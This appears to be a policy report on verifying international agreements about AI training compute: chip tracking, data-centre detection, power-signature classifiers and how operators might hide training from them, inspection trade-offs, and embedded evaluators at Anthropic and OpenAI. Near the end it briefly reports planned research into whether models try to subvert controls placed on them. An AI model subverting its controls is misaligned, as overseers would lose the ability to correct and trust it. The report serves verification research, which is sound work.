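Outsiders have to estimate the totals. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a database of chip sales, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, that Epoch AI published in January 2026. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them, 1.1 million can be traced only to China, and about 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies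 and unknown owners. This last group could carry out about 100 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once by the first estimate above. Most of these chips probably do ordinary commercial work, but this can't be confirmed from the records. The records also don't give a location, since a company may spread its chips over dozens of sites.

Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs records for surges in chip imports beyond what a region's declared data centres need. This would have helped little at Horinger, because Huawei's chips are Chinese and customs records cover only goods that cross a border.

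Despite these gaps, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to relying on detecting secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, a covert site may be hard to find, and several sites can work together as one. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, B would need to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement started. A and B could begin recording new chip sales when they sign, so that the stock of untraced chips stops growing during the ratification gap.

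### People who know what a site is for

An engineer, a contractor or a neighbour may know things that images don't show, such as who uses a building and for what. Western governments learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme largely from a defector. Wasil and colleagues propose legal protection, secure channels and rewards for people who report undeclared AI sites. They cite an American programme that pays financial whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million out of a $415 million settlement.

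A treaty that imposes no fines could not fund rewards from penalties. People who report a secret government project may also face prison, and the authorities may keep them from contacting anyone abroad. Smaller sites are the hardest to see, and B is also least likely to hear about them because they employ fewer people. Nobody can estimate the error rate of this evidence. A witness may be mistaken or dishonest, so B would want to check the account against images or purchase records.

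*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines the methods. Information from suppliers, news reports and satellite images would direct inspectors to suspicious sites, which they would visit to determine what is there. A and B can do everything except the inspections until their agreement enters into force.

### Epoch AI's tracking as a public test

Epoch AI's database of large AI data centres is the best public evidence of what outsiders can find. Epoch's researchers learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then study them with satellite images, permits and company documents. They have also found some by accident. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, for example, they discovered Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

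Epoch AI's database of frontier data centres has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced it in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By 30 November 2026 it covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The range is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate, based on chip sales.

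Most of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is probably not secret. The database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach about 100 MW or more when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Epoch AI says that many smaller sites are harder to find and could together add up to significant computing power. A site built for a single 10²⁶ run could easily be among them.

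The site ranked largest has changed more than once in recent months. Colossus 2 was first in September at about 946 MW, but by 6 November Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it at about 1,037 MW. Epoch AI still ranked them in that order on 27 November, but three days later it ranked Colossus 2 first again at 1,246 MW. The extra 300 MW cannot all have appeared in three days, so much of the change must reflect a revised estimate. That 300 MW is more than six times the power of the 45 MW run, so B could miss enough new capacity for several such runs at a site it already watches closely. With an error factor of 1.4, the true figure for Colossus 2 could be between about 890 and 1,740 MW, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

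Horinger is the more relevant case for two rival states because Epoch AI had to study it from abroad. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents with 170 MW of power in August 2026, about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity at the time. Even at half its 8-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation, Horinger could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about five weeks. But the site was never secret. It began with an official ceremony, and a local government notice helped Epoch AI estimate when the next building would open.

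### From a building to a training run

Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, by the latest estimate. If all of them worked on one run at 40 per cent of their 8-bit speed, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day. About 1 per cent of them could do the same run in 90 days while the rest answered users' requests. The site would look much the same from above in both cases, so B would need measurements of the chips' power use or network traffic to tell them apart.

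The owner of a data centre may not be the AI developer using it either. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the site's capacity. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2. Epoch AI often cannot find out how much of a site each company rents. B might therefore see that A had enough capacity for a large run without knowing which company to ask about, unless A required cloud providers to check and report who their customers are.

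Spreading training over several sites weakens the inference further. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. By the first estimate above, a 10²⁶ run would need about seven such groups, each drawing around 7 MW. Slow connections between sites make this inefficient because the groups have to exchange a lot of data, but better training methods are reducing the problem. If B judged each site separately, it could correctly conclude that none was large enough and still miss the run. B would therefore need to estimate how much undeclared capacity A might have in total, which is another reason to count chips as well as buildings.

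Whether a developer would accept that inefficiency depends on whether the rules restrict large runs. Scher and Thiergart expect these runs to stay in a few big data centres if nothing restricts them, and to become covert and widely distributed if states prohibit them. A and B's agreement sets no ceiling, so a commercial developer that declares its run can use the most efficient site. A defence ministry that wants to keep its run secret has an incentive to distribute it despite the inefficiency.

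The public evidence is weakest on deliberate concealment. Epoch AI finds data centres largely through announcements and news, and most of the companies it tracks want customers and investors to know about their sites. Its 46 per cent coverage therefore doesn't show how likely B would be to find a site that A was trying to hide, and no published study appears to have measured that likelihood. A and B could measure part of it with a blind trial before ratification. A would choose several regions, some with data centres of known size and some without, and B's analysts would search them using only outside evidence. The results would give B a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for ordinary sites of each size. Sites that A was actively hiding would probably be harder to find, so the detection rate would be an upper limit for hidden sites.

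## Telling training from other work inside a known data centre

A data centre's electricity use may reveal whether its chips are training a model or doing other work. Suppose State A declares that one of its sites only runs finished models for users, and State B has a meter on the site's power supply that A cannot tamper with. B then needs a way to tell from the readings whether the site is also training a model.

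In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it "likely difficult" to classify chips' work from measurements such as power use if a well-resourced state was trying to hide it. They were more hopeful if inspectors had temporary access to the code. In April 2026 Ansari found no figures for false alarms. Several studies have since measured false alarms, with better results than Scher and Thiergart's warning suggested, but only in simulations and in experiments on at most eight chips at a time.

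### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model. Each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results before any of them starts the next step. They use about 30 per cent less power during the exchange than while they are computing. Each step takes about a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls at regular intervals. At the 45 MW site from the earlier estimate, each swing could be roughly 10 MW. Data centre and grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

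Power use during inference fluctuates quickly, but usually not at any one frequency. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the servers add new requests and remove finished ones at every step.

The frequency of a training run's steps can also change. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for a few seconds to several hours. A test that looks for a single fixed frequency may then miss the run.

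### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of recordings of training that a method flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of recordings without training that it flags. Most methods give each recording a score and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more training but causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same cut-off.

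The number of false alarms also depends on how much time each decision covers. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for every five minutes of recording would produce about three false alarms a day at one site, because a day has 288 five-minute windows.

### A meter on the whole site

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated five-minute recordings from a meter at a data centre's power input. One large job took 90 per cent of the site's AI power, and several small training jobs shared the rest. The large job was a training run in 200 of the recordings and inference in another 200.

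Their method cuts a recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then searches for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next, a technique from sonar. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it detected every run whose beat was steady or varied moderately, and 96 per cent of runs with the most unstable beat tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady beat but only 23 per cent when the beat varied moderately.

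An ordinary meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent. A meter that records only a total every few minutes would not show the beat at all.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who knew the method and tried to defeat it. In 43 of the first 46 settings tested, the method still detected training in at least 95 per cent of the five-minute windows. The strongest concealment they found, in a later test, hid training in 73 per cent of windows.

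A large run lasts for weeks, however, so B can combine the evidence from many windows. For each one, the method calculates *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run that score at least as high. It converts *p* into a number *e*:

*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

The method multiplies these numbers together through the day and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A suspicious window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. An unremarkable window with *p* = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. When there is no large training run, *e* averages at most 1, so the product has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of ever reaching 1,000, provided the windows are independent.

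Kimpson and colleagues applied this test to 200 simulated training runs with the strongest concealment. It detected 44 per cent within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms, or 0.15 per cent, which is consistent with the intended rate. Longer monitoring would probably not have detected most of the remaining runs, because for 25 of the 200 the evidence did not tend to build up over time.

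In an experiment with a very small language model, the concealment also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 per cent. If the same were true of large models, a run that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP when hidden. A company would probably find that too expensive, but a defence ministry with spare chips might accept it.

### False alarms across many sites

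The day-long test would make a large monitoring programme much more practical. If B monitored 500 sites, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each five-minute window would produce about 1,440 false alarms a day. A rate of 0.1 per cent per site per day would produce an average of one every two days.

B would get the second figure by restarting the test at every site each day. If B left the test running, the product would shrink during weeks of ordinary work, and a training run that started later would take a long time to bring it back up.

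Even with only 180 false alarms a year, nearly every site that set off an alarm would be innocent if A hid only one or two runs in that time. B would need a routine way to ask about an alarm without accusing A of a violation. False alarms are also likely to recur at a site whose ordinary work resembles training, since the same work may continue for weeks. The calculation for 500 sites does not allow for this.

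### What the simulation leaves out

Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their simulation on published measurements of chips and data centres. They built the inference part from descriptions of how such systems work and have not checked it against real recordings. They plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

Real inference may be more regular than simulated inference. A company that runs a model over a large collection of documents repeats similar steps for hours, and servers that only read users' prompts may also settle into a cycle. Some non-AI programs repeat a computation in the same way. On a single real chip, the researchers found that the chip's own power management produced a beat of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, a frequency within the range their method searches. They suggest keeping a list of known harmless beats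 for each site. Nobody has yet measured how many false alarms these sources would cause at a real data centre.

Equipment that smooths a site's power use for the benefit of the grid could weaken the regular rise and fall in power that training produces. B would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

It is also unclear how small a share of the site a run can occupy and still be detected. The method detected every run in the simulation, but the smallest used 20 per cent of the site's AI power. A 10²⁶ run would need only about 1 per cent of the chips at Colossus 2, and its beat may well disappear among the other work, so B would probably need meters on separate buildings or rows of chips.

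### Readings from individual chips

Measurements closer to the chip contain more detail. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own counters, which measure quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. They read nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, and fitted a classifier to the results. It detected 98.9 per cent of training with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, for an overall accuracy of 98.2 per cent. On ordinary work, it was also at least 99 per cent accurate on chip models absent from its training data.

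The detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for the hardest concealment, which exploited knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The rate was at least 99.6 per cent when concealed training used several chips at once, partly because traffic between the chips gave further clues. This is encouraging because any run of interest to B would use thousands of chips, but the experiments used no more than eight at a time.

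The false-alarm rate would still be too high for B to act on each reading. If a rate of 3.06 per cent applied to every 30-second window, one chip would produce about 88 false alarms a day. B would have to combine readings over time, as the test for the whole site does.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped an external probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of training, inference and non-AI work, using 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier correctly classified 97 per cent of the recordings, even for language models that it had no examples of. About 55 per cent of the recordings were of training, so labelling every recording "training" would have been about 55 per cent accurate.

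Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training concealed by four methods. They tested the classifier on each method after giving it examples of the other three but not of that one. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training for three methods and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent, but they designed the rule for that method, so the improvement is weak evidence about concealment that nobody has anticipated. Concealment slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent on the models for which they measured the slowdown.

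### On-chip records and external meters

The chip's own counters are already in place, measure several things at once, and can be read without slowing the chip. But the operator controls the software that reads them. If State A controls the site, it could send State B invented values or replay the readings from an earlier, permitted job, and no classifier could correct for that.

Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that their results hold against the owner of the hardware only if the counters resist tampering, the chip signs its readings so that nobody can replace them on the way to the inspector, and the monitoring software is secure against changes. Designing hardware that provides all three protections is still a research problem.

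An external probe avoids this dependence because it measures the current directly, so A could change the reading only by changing what the chip does. But B needs physical access to the hardware and, as Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge, probably continuous supervision at the site. Their probe also measured only one chip. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP could occupy 32,000 chips, and fitting a probe to each would be impractical.

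A meter at the power input is much easier to install and protect, but its readings combine the power use of everything on the site. B could screen a site with the meter and use probes only for a closer look after an alarm. No study has tested this combination.

### Recognising training or checking for undeclared work

The classifiers described so far look for signs of training. Scher and Thiergart also described an alternative in which inspectors record permitted work on the operator's own chips and later flag activity that differs from the recordings.

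| | Recognising training | Flagging departures from declared work |
|---|---|---|
| What B needs beforehand | Examples of training and other work, which it can record on its own chips | Recordings of all the declared work on A's chips |
| What an alarm means | The activity resembles training | The activity differs from what A declared |
| Main weakness | Work unlike any of the examples | Incomplete or corrupted recordings |

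*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the alternative with 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200. The reference data contained only inference and idle periods, yet the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, whether or not the training was concealed.

Kimpson also ran the monitor continuously over recordings from a separate day that included short episodes of hidden training. It detected all 188 episodes that counted towards the result, typically within three seconds of the first training step. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised no false alarms in that half hour, which is too short a test to rule out a true rate of up to about six false alarms an hour during inference.

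If the reference leaves out some of the declared work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which at least makes the mistake obvious. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time.

The more dangerous failure is for the monitor to raise no alarm when it should. In one test, Kimpson included idle periods when setting the cut-off for alarms but left them out of the recordings that defined normal work. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. A corrupted reference can have the same effect. If A trains a model while B is recording the reference, the monitor may treat later training as normal. B would see no alarms and might wrongly conclude that the site was complying.

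B could run some training that both sides know about and check that the monitor flags it. This check exposed the failure that Kimpson produced with the idle periods, because the broken monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of known training. But the check does not always work, because a corrupted monitor in another test still recognised ordinary training while missing concealed training completely. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a template have a similar problem, because they must first establish that the template is genuine.

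The reference also needs to cover more than one day. In Kimpson's small test, which used one small model, a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of the same inference work on other days. A company that serves many models and updates them often would have to keep adding recordings, and nobody has measured how much work that would take.

Classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar work too. Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on the new recordings. One caught all the training in three concealed runs but also labelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other rarely made that mistake but missed one of the concealed runs entirely. These errors occurred even though the original and new recordings came from the same model of chip, so B should not assume that a classifier fitted in its own laboratory will work at A's site.

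An alarm from Kimpson's monitor doesn't distinguish training from other undeclared work, because the monitor was also in alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time that the chip did undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm with an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate without assuming a violation. The method therefore suits a site with a few stable, declared tasks better than a commercial cloud whose customers change their work every hour. A classifier would probably lead to fewer pointless inquiries there, if the examples it learned from covered the customers' work.

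### Newer training methods

The method for whole sites assumes that the chips work in step. In asynchronous training, groups of chips don't wait for one another, so the site may have no common beat. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this case, and no one appears to have tested a run spread across several real sites. If those sites stayed in step, their meters might show matching beats, which could be a clue to such a run.

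Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem because developers already use it widely and much of it resembles inference. None of the four studies appears to have included it among its training workloads. A detector might recognise the shorter periods when the parameters change but classify the rest as ordinary inference. If A and B count the compute used to generate the answers as training compute, B could detect the training and still miss most of its compute.

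### Whether power use reveals the size of a run

At a site where A openly trains models below the threshold, B would learn little from an alarm that showed only that training was under way. B would need to know how many operations the run used.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined whether B could calculate this from electricity use. The total energy *E* depends on the number of operations *C*, the average energy per operation *r*, and the energy *E*₀ that the machine uses for everything else:

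*E* = *r* × *C* + *E*₀

B can measure *E* but does not know *r*. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, *r* ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format and the data. Even when the format was known, *r* ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so with the same amount of energy the chip could do about twice as many operations at the low end of that range as at the high end.

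Kimpson and colleagues then asked how much undeclared work an operator could hide while the total energy looked consistent with the declared work. In an experiment, they hid work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's full capacity, and they calculated that in the worst case power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to as much as 116 per cent of capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the chip runs faster in some number formats than in the declared one.

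Further checks and assumptions reduced the upper limit to 5.9 per cent. One check is to repeat the declared work on trusted hardware and measure its energy use. This would help very little unless B also knew the chip's clock speed, which no inspector can yet measure reliably. The 5.9 per cent figure also assumes that the hidden work resembles one of two measured workloads.

Suppose these percentages applied to a whole site whose chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at top speed. The amount hidden in the experiment would be 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations, about four times A and B's threshold, while the lowest limit would be 5.9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. But nobody has worked out a limit for a whole site, where the operator can also choose how to divide the work among thousands of chips.

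Counting chip time may be more promising than measuring energy. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a register of what its chips do, and that inspectors check the entries and add up the time they cannot account for. A 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100-type chips, by the first estimate in the previous section. If B could account for 90 per cent of the time at a site with just enough chips for that run, the remaining 6.9 million chip-hours would allow a hidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten such sites could still reach the threshold, so B would have to add up the unexplained time across the country. Scher and Thiergart warn that most ways of classifying chips' work do not easily support this accounting.

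A chip that securely counted its own operations would give B a more direct answer. Ansari says such counters still need research and development, and cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips in use had them.

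## What it takes to check a declaration: access, tools, people and mandate

A detector is useful to State B only if B may install it, employs people who understand its readings and has the right to act on them. Verification capacity consists of access, tools, trained people and a mandate. Access means being able to reach the evidence, such as a data centre's logs or power supply. Tools turn the evidence into an estimate, and trained people judge whether the estimate makes sense. A mandate is the right, from a law or an agreement, to request evidence, ask follow-up questions and report the conclusion.

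Suppose State A declares that a training run used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it used 6 × 10²⁶, and State B wants to check. Without access, B can test its instruments on its own chips but not on A's. Without tools, B's inspectors can see A's servers but learn little more than whether they are switched on. If B has both but lacks experienced staff, A can explain away the difference by claiming that its chips ran at 15 per cent of their top speed, when they actually ran at 45. Somebody who has managed a large training run would find 15 per cent suspiciously low, since 20 to 60 per cent is usual. But without a mandate, that person can't make A explain the figure, and the terms of the visit may prevent them from reporting it to B's government.

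### Checks in order of the cooperation they need

Erben and colleagues survey the available checks in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They wrote for the European Commission, which can demand documents from developers. B has no such power over companies in A, so the number of people in A who have to help matters more to B. The table starts with the checks that need the least help from them.

| Check | Whose help B needs | What has to exist first |
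|---|---|---|
| Inferring compute from a model's performance | Nobody's, if the model is public | Nothing new |
| Whistleblowers | One employee's | A safe channel, and ideally legal protection in A |
| Comparing two compute estimates | The developer's | A promise to send both |
| Energy records | The developer's or its electricity supplier's | A promise to share them |
| Cloud providers' usage records | The provider's and its customer's | The customer's consent, or a law |
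| Identifying large cloud customers | Every large provider's | A law in each state with large providers |
| Chip-level logs | Chipmakers', data centre operators' and governments' | New hardware and a right to inspect it |

The first check uses scaling laws to estimate a model's pre-training compute from its test scores. Analysts can predict a model's error on unseen text from its compute, and its test scores from that error, so B could work backwards from the scores. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers report as clearly below a threshold. However, B would overestimate the compute if the developer had better algorithms than its rivals. If algorithms improve as quickly as the research cited earlier suggests, a developer nine months ahead would appear to have used twice as much compute as it did. B also cannot test a model that A's defence ministry keeps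 to itself.

The EU's AI Act already extends general EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. These protections may not help much during a ratification gap, because an engineer who told B about a training run that A had left off a voluntary list would not be reporting a breach of any law.

Once a developer has calculated both the model-based and hardware-based estimates of a run, comparing them takes almost no effort. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten, or figures that contradict the developer's other documents, as evidence of a violation. Smaller differences prove little, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A company could pass this check by understating both estimates equally, but it would have to invent consistent figures for parameters, training data, chips and hours, and a false number of chips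 might conflict with a satellite image or a sales record.

Energy records provide a third estimate. As calculated earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100-type chips uses about 97 gigawatt-hours, or 45 MW for 90 days. Newer chips working with 8-bit numbers would need about 30 gigawatt-hours. A record of 97 gigawatt-hours therefore fits either a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the older chips or one of 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the newer ones, so B also has to know which chips and number format A used.

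Companies that rent out chips already record how many each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Suppose a developer in A rented 20,000 H100-type chips for 90 days. At 60 per cent of their 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed at most 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would support the developer's claim that it stayed below 10²⁶. With 8-bit numbers the limit doubles to about 1.9 × 10²⁶, and the records can no longer show whether the claim is true. A developer could also split a run between several providers, so that no single provider has records of all of it. If a developer owns its data centres, the only usage records would be its own.

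About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so even the Commission would need foreign help to compel most of these records. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their providers for the records and submit them as proof.

Customer identification can reveal runs that nobody declared. Cloud providers would have to find out which customers are renting more than a set amount of compute, who owns them and what they want the chips for, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 called for a basic version that would have made American providers identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models and report them to the Commerce Department. A voluntary scheme would fail because customers with something to hide would choose a provider that doesn't check.

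The most ambitious check, proposed by Yonadav Shavit in 2023, would have chips log their own activity. Inspectors would read the logs regularly, and a tracking system would follow each chip through the supply chain. This could expose both understated and undeclared runs, but Erben and colleagues say the technology is not yet available and would need a worldwide effort.

A and B could therefore start using every check down to cloud records before they have a treaty, as long as developers agree. These checks mainly help a developer that wants B to believe its declaration. To find a run that A is hiding, B would have to rely on whistleblowers and outside observation until A passes new laws or installs new hardware.

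### Three inspections or seven

Inspectors can learn more than they came to find out. This was one difficulty in the 1963 test-ban talks, where Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, because each inspection would also have been an opportunity to spy. Daley points out in War on the Rocks that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so agreeing on five inspections would not have guaranteed a treaty.

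Experts could not have settled the number for them, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 tremors a year remained unexplained and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would find it 6 per cent of the time with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. Good intelligence about where to look would improve both figures. But no seismologist could say whether the higher chance of finding the test was worth four more visits by foreign teams.

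Daley argues that in AI, solving one such problem can make another worse. Suppose B finds that power readings for a whole site are too coarse, and A agrees to supply readings for each row of chips. B can now detect smaller hidden runs, but it can also see when A's laboratory runs experiments and how often its chips fail. A then insists on sending only a daily statement that the site has complied. This protects the laboratory but leaves B unable to investigate an alarm. Opponents of the agreement in B's legislature point to the unexplained alarms and demand inspectors, whose visits would expose even more. Better AI analysis doesn't remove the conflict, because it helps B both to detect violations and to extract secrets from the same data.

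Some technologies are easier to inspect than others. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and looks different from civilian buildings. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, often in a plant full of trade secrets. A large data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but its chips, like a fermenter, can be put to many uses.

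Daley would require any monitoring system to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, a property he calls filterability. The monitored party should be able to check for itself what the monitoring party's instruments collected, what that party kept and whom it told. He considers it conjecture whether monitoring AI chips could achieve this against a hostile state.

### Proving a claim without showing the data

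Some engineers are trying to build systems that prove one narrow claim without revealing anything else. One method is recomputation, in which a device copies some of the data passing between chips and a trusted machine repeats a sample of the work. If the results match, the chips probably did what A declared. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists claims that verification tools might establish, including that a site runs only finished models and that a training run follows agreed code and data. The outside party would not receive the model's parameters, its training data or customers' data.

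The trusted machine still has to process secret data, so both states have to trust it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that the states have verified together and that can analyse private data without disclosing it. A could send encrypted records there, and a program that both sides had examined could compare them with A's declaration. B would receive only the result.

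These techniques weaken Daley's argument when A has declared the run. If B learns only that a declared total is correct to within 30 per cent, it learns little beyond what A declared. Frequent results could still reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, but B doesn't need daily results for a run that lasts three months.

They help much less with undeclared runs. A proof covers only the chips connected to the system, so it cannot show that A has no others. B would still need chip counts, inspections or intelligence, which may expose the sites that A most wants to protect. A may also suspect that the devices are being used to spy on it, and B may suspect that A has tampered with them. Daley's argument is therefore strongest for secret military runs, which B has most reason to worry about.

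Nobody has yet shown that these systems can withstand a determined state. Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be more informative than a developer's account of its own product.

### How long the tools would take

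Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training over small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that treaties may have to cover. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a joint project, but that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years.

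The five-year figure is a judgement, and the five years begin only when governments start the work. Estimates cited by Ansari suggest that chips that count their own operations would probably take longer, because they have to replace the chips already in use. Harack and colleagues' plan relies instead on dedicated devices installed in data centres. David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* in December 2026 that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy, though he stresses that he is not an expert. If A and B started work when they signed, they could complete much of it during a long wait for ratification.

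They would also have to agree on who builds the tools, since A is unlikely to trust a device that B designed alone. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who include Chinese and Western researchers, consider how the United States and China could carry out research on verification that both would trust. They discuss how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check, and describe three complementary ways to check them, through oversight, proof and infrastructure. Outside evaluators would seem to fit under oversight, recomputation under proof, and chip-level logs under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues add that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

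### Which public bodies could check a declaration now

No public body appears to have all four parts of verification capacity. The EU's AI Office has the strongest mandate, thanks to its powers under the AI Act, but it works for the EU and has no mandate to check a declaration on behalf of another state. Some of its technical expertise has come from a pool of 15 external experts, who worked between September 2024 and June 2025 on how to apply the rules for general-purpose models. Erben and colleagues' study was one result of that work.

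The American and British institutes have technical staff but a weaker mandate. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has a budget of about $15 million a year, according to the Slovenian newspaper article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in Delo. The test-ban commission's 2025 budget was about nine times that. Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million, although British developers released one notable model last year and American developers released 59. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with these bodies as voluntary. The institutes test models for dangerous abilities and security flaws, but these tests do not measure how much compute went into training.

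China's government has extensive authority over technology companies but divides oversight among its cyberspace regulator, its planning commission and several ministries. Delo reports that some of these agencies lack technical capacity. Many of the best-qualified experts work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's models or logs. To check declarations, China would need to bring its experts into government, and the United States would need to give its experts legal powers.

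### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed first, on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly did the same. Both companies have since started pilots, but on different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can question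 the redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work and also runs a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

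Anthropic's arrangement could become useful for checking compute. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive material that Anthropic can't publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. METR may therefore be able to see the compute figures. But if "model architecture" includes the number of parameters, METR could not use the model-based formula and would have no second estimate to compare with the hardware figure.

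OpenAI announced four pilots with outside evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the non-profit research laboratory will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and test the company's monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

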